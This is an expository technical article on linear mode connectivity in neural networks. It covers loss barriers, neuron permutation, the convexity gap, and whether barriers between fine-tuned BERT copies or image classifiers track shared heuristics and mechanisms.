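# Linear connectivity as a signature of shared generalization strategies and mechanisms in neural networks

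## Loss barriers and three meanings of "the same mechanism"

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, and many different settings of them do equally well on the training examples. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point, or in the order of the examples, usually end at different settings with almost the same accuracy. The two networks may still work differently. For example, one may have learned what an animal looks like and the other what sort of ground it usually stands on, yet both would get similar scores on an ordinary test.

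Linear connectivity is a property of a pair of networks, tested by drawing a straight line between their weights and measuring how well the networks along that line perform. For some pairs, every network on the line performs about as well as the two at the ends, while for others, performance collapses in the middle. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied this in text classifiers in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, and Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied it in image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. Both groups linked the collapse to networks that solve the task by different means. If the link is reliable, the weights of two networks contain information about how each one works that is missing from their test scores.

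### Weights, loss and the line between two networks

Write $\theta_A$ for the full list of network A's weights and $\theta_B$ for network B's. Each list is a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a number for how wrong the network with weights $\theta$ is on some dataset, with zero for a perfect fit. Interpolation mixes the two lists, weight by weight:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

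At $\alpha = 1$ this is network A, at $\alpha = 0$ it is network B, and at $\alpha = 1/2$ it is the midpoint network, whose weights are the averages of A's and B's. Every point on the line is a complete network that we can run and score. Mixing weights is much riskier than averaging the two networks' answers. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of image classifiers from the same starting weights with different data orders. For all but the smallest network, the error along the line between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing.

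The loss barrier puts a number on that rise. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it as

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\alpha}\Big[\,L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

The term in round brackets is what the loss would be if it changed at a steady rate from one endpoint to the other. The barrier is the largest amount by which the actual loss exceeds this value. It cannot be negative, because the excess at each endpoint is zero.

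Frankle and colleagues had defined the barrier slightly differently, as the highest value on the line minus the plain average of the two endpoint values. The two versions agree when the endpoints are equally good but can disagree when they are not. If A has a loss of 0.2, B has a loss of 0.6, and the loss climbs in a straight line from one to the other, the barrier measured against the straight line is 0. Measured against the plain average, it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, although the loss never rises above that of the worse endpoint. The plain-average version is always at least half the difference between the endpoint losses. It can also be too small. If the loss jumps to 0.6 a tenth of the way from A to B and goes no higher, the straight-line reference at that point is 0.24 and the barrier is 0.36, while the plain-average version still gives 0.2.

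Entezari and colleagues prefer the straight-line reference because it assigns no barrier to a loss that changes linearly. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) and *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis, still use the older version, on the condition that the endpoint losses are roughly equal. This condition causes no problems for two equally accurate networks on ordinary test data, but it often fails on data that one network handles badly, and comparisons of mechanism depend on such data. From here on, "loss barrier" means the straight-line version.

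In practice, researchers sample the line at a few points. Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$. Juneja and colleagues used steps of 0.1 and tested each network on 512 random examples. Entezari and colleagues reported only the midpoint, because it came within 0.0001 of the true maximum in their experiments. A barrier measures only the worst point on the line, so it can miss other changes in performance. For example, Kiss and colleagues matched up the neurons of two networks and found that accuracy improves slightly near each end of the line before dropping toward the middle. The improvement averaged about 0.2 percentage points in one set of wide image classifiers.

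### Basins, curved paths and reordered neurons

Two networks are linearly connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. This is usually called linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is one of the low-loss solutions that training can reach. The cut-off for "close to zero" varies. Frankle and colleagues treated a rise in error of less than 2% as zero, while *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) gives the typical threshold as the noise expected from estimating the loss on a finite sample.

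A basin is a region of weight space in which trained networks are linearly connected to one another. Juneja and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which any weighted average of any number of networks in the basin must have a loss no more than a small tolerance above the same weighted average of their losses. The difference matters for three or more networks, because the lines connecting three networks can all be free of barriers while the loss rises inside the triangle they form.

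Low-loss paths between networks are easy to find if the path may bend. Crisostomi describes work by Garipov and colleagues, who joined separate solutions by a path of two straight segments. Lubana and colleagues use a smooth curve, $(1-t)^2\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\theta_{AB} + t^2\theta_B$, and train the bend point $\theta_{AB}$ to keep the loss low along the curve. They also argue from earlier proofs that, with enough surplus weights, some continuous low-loss path exists even between networks that use completely different features of the input. A curved low-loss path is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism. Straight low-loss paths are rarer. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), they commonly appear when the networks share an early stretch of training or when their neurons have been matched first.

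Matching is necessary because the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's position in weight space but not the function it computes. For example, a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons can compute $|x|$ if the first neuron passes on $x$ when $x$ is positive and the second passes on $-x$ when $x$ is negative. A copy with the neurons swapped also computes $|x|$, but its incoming weights are −1 and +1 instead of +1 and −1. Averaging the two networks' incoming weights gives 0 for both neurons, so the midpoint network outputs 0 for every input. A barrier therefore separates the two networks, even though they differ only in the order of their neurons. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings for a simple network with three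 layers of 512 neurons. Permutation alignment reorders B's neurons before interpolation, so that each is paired with the neuron in A that has the most similar weights or activations (the values that neurons take on a given input). Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, after a suitable reordering, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, have no barrier between them. If that held without exception, differences in mechanism could not produce barriers that remain after reordering.

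### Cues, heuristics and diagnostic sets

Suppose a photo collection shows cows in meadows and camels in deserts. A network can learn to tell them apart by the animal's shape or by the colour of the ground, which is simpler and nearly as accurate on these photos. Ground colour is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in this collection but not in general. "Green ground, so cow" is a heuristic, a simple rule that works on most of the training data but fails on cases built to break it. A diagnostic set is a set of such cases, for example cows on beaches and camels on lawns. New photos drawn in the same way as the original collection are in-distribution data, and networks that learned either cue do well on them. The beach cows are out-of-distribution data, and only a network that learned the animal's shape can be expected to classify them correctly.

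Language tasks have shortcuts of the same kind. Juneja and colleagues study networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat", yet all three sentences contain the same key words. A network that only checks for shared words will accept both conclusions. HANS, a diagnostic set McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, contains many pairs like the second, where word matching gives the wrong answer.

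### Three senses of "the same mechanism"

The least demanding sense is a *shared strategy*, meaning that two networks succeed and fail alike on diagnostic sets. Juneja and colleagues use this sense. Testing it requires only the networks' answers, but the result depends on which diagnostic sets researchers have built.

Lubana and colleagues compare networks by their *shared invariances*. They change one attribute of the input at a time, such as the background behind an animal, and check whether the network's loss goes up. Two networks are similar if the same changes leave both unaffected. Because the test isolates single attributes, it can distinguish networks that behave the same on a diagnostic set. For example, one network might rely on the colour of the ground and another on its texture. Both would fail on cows standing on sand, because sand differs from grass in both colour and texture,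 so they would share a strategy on a diagnostic set of such images. Tinting the sand green without changing its texture would change only the first network's answer.

The most demanding sense is a *shared algorithm*, in which two networks carry out the same internal computation. Behaviour alone cannot establish this. One person can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another can multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both methods give the same answer whatever number the sum ends at, so comparing answers cannot show that the methods differ. For networks, evidence of a shared algorithm comes from tracing the computation through the weights and activations.

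Two networks that perform the same computation throughout will also share the same invariances and the same strategy. But shared invariances do not guarantee a shared strategy, because Lubana and colleagues treat invariance as yes-or-no. Suppose two networks both use shape and background, but when these conflict, the first classifies by background and the second by shape. Neither network is invariant to either attribute, so they count as similar under the definition, although they would give opposite answers for an image of a cow at the beach.

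### Necessary and sufficient

The proposal that barriers track mechanisms contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that a low barrier is *necessary* for a shared mechanism, so a high barrier would prove that two networks use different mechanisms. Finding two networks that share a mechanism despite a high barrier would refute this claim. The second is that a low barrier is *sufficient*, so a low barrier would prove that two networks share a mechanism. Finding two networks with different mechanisms and a low barrier would refute it.

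| | Low barrier | High barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Fits both claims | Counterexample to "necessary" |
| Different mechanisms | Counterexample to "sufficient" | Fits both claims |

Lubana and colleagues conjecture only that a low barrier is necessary for two networks to share a mechanism, and they state that their claims allow linearly connected networks to have different mechanisms. The conjecture holds "up to architectural symmetries", meaning that a barrier counts only if no reordering of neurons removes it. Without this proviso, the two versions of $|x|$ above would refute the conjecture. The proviso also makes the conjecture harder to test, because nobody can search $10^{3498}$ orderings, and a barrier that survives one alignment method might disappear under a better one. Juneja and colleagues make the looser claim that linear connectivity "can indicate" a shared strategy,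 where a low barrier suggests the same strategy and a high barrier suggests different ones. This claim describes a tendency across many networks, so one exception does not refute it.

The strength of a claim about barriers and mechanisms depends on what "mechanism" means. Pairs of networks that share an algorithm are a small subset of those that share a strategy, so it is a much stronger claim that every pair with a shared strategy has a low barrier than that every pair with a shared algorithm does. When the claim is that a low barrier is sufficient for a shared mechanism, the stronger version is the one about algorithms, because a low barrier might guarantee that two networks fail on the same examples without guaranteeing anything about their internal computation. Evidence for a claim about one sense of "mechanism" therefore does not automatically support the same claim about another.

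### Which data the loss comes from

The loss barrier between two networks depends on the dataset used to measure it. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) describes large regions of weight space in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. For example, if one corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the training outputs. Two networks that differ only in those weights have a barrier of exactly zero on the training images, but their outputs may differ on an image where that pixel is bright.

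Even the choice between training and test data can decide whether a pair of networks counts as connected. Entezari and colleagues report barriers in the training loss by default. Frankle and colleagues found that training and test error gave essentially the same results for their smaller networks, but not for Inception-v3, a large image classifier. They trained copies of it from successively later checkpoints of a single run. The copies were linearly connected by test error if they split off about 16% of the way into training or later, but they were not connected by training error at any checkpoint examined.

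Loss barriers can differ even more between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Juneja and colleagues found that on the straight line between a word-matching network and one that resists the word-matching rule, in-distribution loss peaked in the middle, but loss on HANS, the out-of-distribution data, had no matching peak. On curved paths between such networks, in-distribution loss was nearly constant and loss on HANS peaked. Lubana and colleagues scored each path on four versions of the test images: with the spurious cue in place, with it removed, with it randomized, and with it kept but the underlying picture swapped for another.

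From here on, "barrier" means a barrier in the in-distribution loss unless the text names other data. This kind of barrier has the most practical interest because it would be useful when there is no good diagnostic set on which to compare the two networks directly. Juneja and colleagues found that a barrier-based measure computed from the training loss alone was strongly related to accuracy on HANS.

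## Sorting fine-tuned models into basins and comparing their heuristics

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for one task. Two copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with almost the same weights, so one might expect no barrier between them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models, still presents this as the normal case, explaining that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the copies stay in the pretrained model's basin.

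Juneja and colleagues found exceptions on three text classification tasks, with barriers between some of the fine-tuned models on each task. They then sorted the models into groups by these barriers and checked whether the groups relied on different heuristics.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Juneja and colleagues took the networks for their first task from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, on a dataset called MNLI. Each MNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

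The copies behaved similarly on new MNLI examples. Their accuracies all fell between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526.

They differed much more on HANS, the diagnostic set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built to expose three heuristics:

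- Lexical overlap: the hypothesis follows if all its words appear in the premise. This rule wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor".
- Subsequence: the hypothesis follows if it is an unbroken run of words from the premise. This wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced".
- Constituent: the hypothesis follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

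Networks can learn these heuristics from MNLI because they usually work there. The training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical-overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. For each heuristic, HANS has 5,000 pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one. The scores below come from the second kind, in which the hypothesis never follows from the premise. A network that always applies the heuristic therefore scores 0%, while random guessing scores 50%.

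On the lexical-overlap pairs, the 100 copies scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28%. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, scores ranged from 0% to 66%. The copies varied less on the other two heuristics, scoring 1% to 14% on subsequence pairs and 3% to 24% on constituent pairs. Juneja and colleagues call the networks with high scores "generalizing" and those with low scores "heuristic", but these labels are relative, since even the best copy was only slightly better than guessing on lexical overlap.

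### Paraphrase and grammar tasks

Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned another 100 copies of BERT on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a collection of about 400,000 question pairs labelled as duplicates or not. Word matching works well here too. About 1,000 of the pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of these are duplicates.

The diagnostic set for this task is PAWS-QQP. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) made it by swapping words within Quora questions and asking people to judge the results. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which use the same words but have different meanings. Zhang and colleagues found that BERT fine-tuned on QQP correctly classified over 90% of ordinary QQP pairs but only 33% of PAWS-QQP pairs.

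The third task was CoLA, where the network classifies sentences as acceptable English ("Betsy buttered the toast") or unacceptable ("Betsy buttered at the toast"). The sentences come from linguistics papers, and the out-of-distribution set uses papers not used in the training set. This tests whether a network can recognize unfamiliar kinds of error, rather than whether it follows one particular heuristic. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 copies of BERT on CoLA. They used different training code for this task because it produced more pronounced barriers, so the CoLA results are a poor guide to how often barriers appear in ordinary training.

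### The first barriers

To test whether barriers were related to heuristics, Juneja and colleagues took the five MNLI networks with the highest lexical-overlap scores and the five with the lowest. They interpolated between pairs of networks and measured the loss on MNLI. Pairs within either group were well connected, while pairs with one network from each group tended to have a barrier.

The loss on HANS, by contrast, was much lower in the middle of the line between two low-scoring networks than at either end. Juneja and colleagues conclude that this region of weight space contains networks that generalize better than the ones training produced. The evidence for this is mixed, because lower loss on HANS did not always come with higher accuracy. Loss also depends on a network's confidence, so it can fall when the network becomes less confident in its wrong answers without correcting any of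 them.

They also mapped the MNLI loss across the triangle with three networks at its corners. When the three included both high and low scorers, a large region of high loss covered the centre and extended into the edges joining high scorers to low scorers. The loss rose less in the centre when the three networks were similar, and least when all three were high scorers. So networks that are connected in pairs may still not form a basin in Juneja and colleagues' stricter sense.

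### The convexity gap

The ordinary loss barrier can miss a bump in the middle of a line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on the line from one network to another are 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5. The straight-line reference between the endpoint losses is 0.5 everywhere, and the loss never exceeds it, so the barrier is 0. But the loss still rises from 0.3 to 0.45 between the two low points.

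The convexity gap detects this kind of rise. Juneja and colleagues define it as the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le1} B(\theta_\beta,\theta_\gamma).$$

Here $\theta_\beta$ and $\theta_\gamma$ are any two points on the line between A and B, and $B$ is the loss barrier between those two points. In the example, the largest barrier is between the second and fourth points, which both have a loss of 0.3. The midpoint between them has a loss of 0.45, so the convexity gap is 0.15.

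The convexity gap is never smaller than the ordinary barrier, because the whole line is one of the sub-segments. It is zero only if the loss is convex along the line, meaning that no part of the curve rises above the straight line joining that part's ends. If a set of networks forms a basin under the strict definition with tolerance $\epsilon$, no pair in the set has a convexity gap above $\epsilon$. The reverse does not hold, because the gap is measured between only two networks at a time.

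Image classifiers can produce the same double dip. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports lines where some interpolated networks had a lower loss than the endpoints. Between these low points, loss rose and accuracy fell. The paper measures the barrier from the average of the low points instead of from the endpoints.

On MNLI, groups based on the ordinary barrier had a correlation of −0.49 with lexical-overlap accuracy, while Juneja and colleagues report a much stronger correlation for groups based on the convexity gap. When they halved the number of test examples to 256, this correlation weakened to −0.65, but every network stayed in the same group.

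### From pairwise gaps to two clusters

Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap for each of the 4,950 pairs among the 100 networks, using the ordinary MNLI validation loss. They then applied spectral clustering, a method for finding groups when only the distances between items are known. The method links every pair of networks, with a stronger link where the gap is smaller. It uses the matrix of these links to calculate a new position for each network, so that strongly linked networks are close together. It then divides these positions into two clusters with centres $c_1$ and $c_2$.

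A network at position $w$ then gets the score

$$\|w-c_1\|-\|w-c_2\|,$$

which is negative if the network is closer to the first centre, positive if it is closer to the second, and near zero at the boundary. HANS plays no part in the calculation, so any relationship between this score and HANS accuracy is a finding about the networks and not a product of the method. On MNLI the relationship was strong. It was also gradual: within the better-scoring cluster, networks near the boundary behaved a little more like heuristic ones.

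The table below compares the clusters by accuracy on MNLI and HANS, F1 on QQP and PAWS-QQP, and the Matthews correlation coefficient on CoLA. F1 combines the share of true duplicates that the network finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are correct. The Matthews correlation coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The last two columns give the distance from the large cluster's mean to the small cluster's mean and to the small cluster's best network, in standard deviations of the large cluster.

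| Test set | Large cluster, mean (SD) | Small cluster, mean (SD) | Distance to small cluster's mean | Distance to small cluster's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 (0.002) | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| HANS lexical overlap | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| QQP | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| PAWS-QQP | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| CoLA, in-distribution | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one network) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
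| CoLA, out-of-distribution | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one network) | −2.60 | −2.60 |

On MNLI, 12 networks formed the small cluster and 88 formed the large one. The clusters' MNLI accuracy differed by only half a percentage point, or about 49 of the 9,815 examples. On HANS lexical overlap, the large cluster's accuracy was three times the small cluster's, and no network in the small cluster scored above about 16%.

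The large cluster varied widely, though. The best copy of all, at 55%, must belong to it, and that is 25 percentage points above the cluster's mean, a larger gap than the roughly 20 points between the two cluster means. Membership in the small cluster is therefore a good guide to how a network handles lexical overlap, and a much better one than membership in the large cluster.

### Syntax and bags of words

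The small cluster did worse on the lexical-overlap pairs, but the networks that did well on the constituent pairs tended to be in it. Juneja and colleagues explain this reversal by noting that a network must identify the grammatical units of a sentence to follow the constituent rule, whereas the lexical-overlap rule requires only an unordered list of words (a bag of words). They interpret the networks in the large cluster as sensitive to syntax and the heuristics that come with it, and those in the small cluster as mostly matching words.

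The reversal also rules out the simpler explanation that the clusters differ only in how likely their networks are to answer "entailed". The correct answer to all these pairs is "not entailed", so networks that were generally less likely to answer "entailed" would do better on every heuristic, but one cluster did worse on one heuristic and better on another.

The bag-of-words reading does not fit perfectly either. McCoy and colleagues point out that the constituent rule is a special case of the lexical-overlap rule, because a grammatical unit of the premise contains only words from the premise. A network that only matched words would therefore fail the constituent pairs as well, so the networks in the small cluster must be using something else too. For example, they might treat "if" or "unless" as a sign that the hypothesis does not follow. That would require no knowledge of grammar, but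 it would need a separate test.

Juneja and colleagues considered whether the clusters differ in their sensitivity to word order rather than to syntax. They rejected this because cluster membership poorly predicted performance on subsequence pairs, which depend on order. This argument is fairly weak because the 100 copies all scored between 1% and 14% on those pairs, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so there was little variation for cluster membership to predict.

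*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared the ten best and ten worst of the same BERT copies on lexical overlap. It stitched them together in pairs, passing the output of one copy's early layers directly to the later layers of another. Joining two copies from the same group barely reduced accuracy on MNLI, whatever the depth of the join. Copies from different groups could also be joined in the early layers, but accuracy dropped significantly when the join came more than three-quarters of the way through.

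The two kinds of network therefore seem to process sentences in compatible ways until the last few layers. This result comes closer than HANS scores could to showing that the networks within each group share an algorithm, although it does not identify the algorithm. Brown and colleagues chose their groups by HANS score rather than by cluster, so the ten lowest-scoring copies may not all belong to the small cluster of 12.

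### Whether the clusters reflect accuracy instead of strategy

In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy usually rise and fall together, so the clusters might separate better networks from worse ones, and the differences on HANS might reflect overall quality. Juneja and colleagues raise this objection and give three replies.

They first compare how cleanly the clusters separate on each test. All 12 networks in the small MNLI cluster scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the large cluster's mean on lexical overlap, but some were only 1 standard deviation below it on MNLI. This comparison depends on the small cluster's best network, but the cluster means are further apart on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on HANS (1.86). The data therefore do not clearly show which test better describes the split.

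The results on the constituent pairs are stronger evidence that the clusters reflect more than general quality. Networks that did better on these pairs tended to do worse on MNLI, whereas generally better networks should have done better on both.

The last reply uses CoLA, where only one of the 48 networks had substantial barriers to the others, so it formed a cluster by itself. It had the highest out-of-distribution score, 2.6 standard deviations above the mean of the rest, but an ordinary in-distribution score. The paper's text gives the in-distribution difference as 0.6 standard deviations, but its table correctly gives 0.06, since the scores are 0.601 and 0.600 and the standard deviation is 0.017. The corrected figure helps the paper's case, but a single network is not much evidence. If barriers had nothing to do with generalization, the isolated network would still have a 1 in 48 chance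 of being the top scorer.

The QQP results support the objection, because the clusters separate much more cleanly by ordinary QQP score than by PAWS-QQP score. Even the small cluster's best network was 5 standard deviations below the large cluster's mean on QQP, compared with 0.6 on PAWS-QQP. Juneja and colleagues accept this and suggest that PAWS-QQP may not capture the difference between the two clusters' strategies.

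The PAWS-QQP scores are also hard to interpret. The cluster means differ by only 0.012, on a test set of 677 pairs. About 31% of all PAWS-QQP pairs are duplicates. If the share is similar in the test set, always answering "duplicate" would give an F1 of about 0.48, higher than either cluster's mean. The QQP result shows that networks can fall into two basins, but it is weak evidence that the networks in one of them avoid word matching.

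The MNLI and QQP test sets are not public, so Juneja and colleagues measured both in-distribution accuracy and the convexity gaps on the same validation examples. Small differences between runs on one set of examples may not carry over to another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on another paraphrase task. Validation and test scores were nearly uncorrelated across runs, and the top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09% better than average on the test set. Some of the in-distribution difference between the clusters might therefore disappear on new examples. Measuring accuracy on a separate set would show how much.

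### Neuron order and curved paths

Juneja and colleagues also checked whether differences in neuron order could explain the barriers. They used the matching methods from Ainsworth and colleagues' *Git Re-Basin* to try to match neurons across runs within each attention head (one of the parallel units that pass information between words). The best match left every neuron where it was, as one would expect of copies that start from the same pretrained weights, so reordering is an unlikely explanation for the clusters. They note that a reordering their method did not find could still remove the barriers.

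The clusters are separate only along straight lines. Curved paths join the two kinds of network with almost no change in MNLI loss, although HANS loss peaks along the way. Many networks that do equally well on MNLI therefore rely on word matching, and some can be reached from a generalizing network without crossing a barrier in MNLI loss. The paper calls it notable that training still ends so often at a generalizing network. Networks deep inside either cluster also moved closer to its centre as training went on.

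### RoBERTa has barriers but no clear clusters

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with slightly different settings and training objective. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa on MNLI and repeated the analysis. These copies did significantly better on lexical overlap than the BERT copies. The convexity gaps between them were about as large as those between BERT copies, but there were no clear clusters. The clustering method still divided the networks into two groups, as it would for any data, but the gaps did not follow that division.

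This result is the hardest in the paper to reconcile with the claim that barriers track strategies. If large gaps mark different strategies, the RoBERTa copies should differ in strategy, but sorting them by lexical-overlap accuracy revealed no pattern in the gaps. The copies may differ in ways that HANS does not test, or they may share a strategy despite the gaps, which would mean that a shared strategy does not require a low barrier. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

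Juneja and colleagues suggest that the simple split in BERT may be a sign that BERT would benefit from more pretraining, but later work shows that more pretraining does not reliably remove barriers. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order, so any barrier between the two at the end was due to that change. They did this with MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT with saved checkpoints, starting from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two tasks related to MNLI, the checkpoint with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a newer and larger language model, on maths problems.

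A long pretraining run can leave a model more prone to barriers, which makes the RoBERTa result less surprising but does not explain why the clusters disappeared. Kwok and colleagues did not test which heuristics their networks used.

The fine-tuning procedure also matters. When Juneja and colleagues trained only the classifier on top of BERT before fine-tuning the whole network, the convexity gaps shrank greatly and only a slight outlier remained. Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI therefore does not inevitably produce two basins.

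### Newer language models

Research on larger models has mostly tested parts of the original design. Many developers now fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. This restricts how far the weights can move. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that barriers between LoRA-tuned language models grow with longer training but stay below 0.35 even when the models are heavily overfitted. The paper measures barriers against the plain average of the endpoint losses. It attributes their moderate size to LoRA, suggesting that the method keeps the models inside the pretrained basin.

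Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, ran the experiment closest to the MNLI one. For each of three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, they trained one LoRA adapter on English data and others on translations of the same data. They then interpolated between the English adapter and each of the others, measuring performance in the other language. One of their tasks, as in MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Across the 27 pairs (nine languages for each of three models), accuracy was mostly flat along the line between the two adapters.

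With BERT, where 12 networks in 100 belong to the small cluster, about 21% of randomly chosen pairs have one network in each cluster. If the larger models split in the same way, five or six of the 27 pairs should have had a barrier. The flat lines are therefore some evidence that the larger models do not split this way. But Lee and colleagues measured accuracy, which can hide changes in loss, and did not test the adapters on HANS. The adapters may all use the same heuristics, or they may use different ones without a barrier between them.

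On maths problems, by contrast, most pairs failed Lee and colleagues' test for connectivity, even though they kept only pairs where training in the other language had improved on the original model. To pass, a pair must have no barrier, and the English adapter must perform as well as the other one. Llama 3.1 on Bengali and Qwen3 on Thai had barriers, with performance dropping between endpoints that performed similarly. For Qwen3 on Bengali and Swahili, performance rose steadily from the English adapter to the other one, so the adapters differ in ability but have no barrier between them.

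*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes another experiment, which used pairs of models trained in two ways to answer in the same language (French, German or Spanish). One learned from correct answers in that language, and the other learned to imitate a model instructed to use it. In all 33 combinations of model and language, the network midway between the pair kept the behaviour, while moving the same distance in a random direction never preserved it. This fits the claim that networks with the same behaviour are connected. It provides little evidence about whether a barrier separates networks with different strategies, the question on which the RoBERTa result leaves the most doubt.

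All 100 BERT copies on MNLI also shared one set of pretrained weights, and changing those weights can affect generalization. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes Pythia language models from ten pretraining runs that differed only in random seed. After the same fine-tuning, the models had to combine two facts they had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller version and 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger one. Comparing barriers across such runs would be harder, because networks with different pretraining may have their neurons in a different order.

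HANS scores vary continuously, so any line between "heuristic" and "generalizing" networks is partly arbitrary. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found a much sharper split. They trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using 50 random seeds for each training set. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Both rules gave the right answer on all the training questions, and every model scored 100% on new questions of the same kind.

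The models that settled into stable behaviour scored either 100% or 0% on questions where the rules disagree. With some mixtures of training data, both outcomes appeared, depending only on the seed. These models would provide a cleaner test than BERT of whether barriers track strategies. If they do, barriers should remain after neuron matching between models that follow different rules, but not between models that follow the same one.

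## Testing linear paths between image classifiers with planted cues

The BERT copies differed in strategy by chance, and Juneja and colleagues had to infer each copy's strategy from its scores on diagnostic sets. Lubana and colleagues created the difference deliberately by adding an artificial cue to ordinary photographs and training some image classifiers with the cue and others without it. They then measured performance along the paths between the classifiers. Planting the cue also let them measure how much each network relied on it, by deleting it, scrambling it or attaching it to the wrong photograph.

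### Defining similarity by what a network ignores

The definition of similarity begins with a *data-generating process*, an imagined procedure that produces the images. A list of numbers $z=(z_1,\dots,z_m)$ describes each image, with one number per factor, such as the animal's shape, the background, or the position of a planted box. The process $\mathcal{G}$ turns the list into an image $x$ and a label $y$. Lubana and colleagues assume that the factors vary independently and that each image comes from only one list, so the list can in principle be recovered from the image.

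A *unit intervention* $\mathcal{A}_i^{\alpha}$ sets factor $i$ to the value $\alpha$ and leaves the other factors alone. Its effect on an image is

$$\mathcal{E}(x;\mathcal{A}_i^{\alpha})=\mathcal{G}_X\big(\mathcal{A}_i^{\alpha}(\mathcal{G}_X^{-1}(x))\big),$$

where $\mathcal{G}_X$ is the part of the process that produces the image. From the inside out, the formula recovers the list behind the image, changes one entry and generates a new image. If $x$ shows a cow in a meadow and factor $i$ is the background, setting it to "beach" gives the same cow on a beach.

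A network is *invariant* to interventions on factor $i$ if they leave its average loss unchanged:

$$L(f(\mathcal{D};\theta))=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,L\big(f(\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{D};\mathcal{A}_i^{\alpha});\theta)\big).$$

The left side is the loss on the original dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The right side is the loss after the intervention, averaged over all values of the factor. The set $\mathcal{I}(\theta)$ contains all interventions to which the network is invariant. Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if $\mathcal{I}(\theta_A)=\mathcal{I}(\theta_B)$. With shape and background as the only factors, a network that uses only shape has the set {background}, and a network that uses only the background has the set {shape}. These networks are therefore dissimilar even if both classify every training image correctly.

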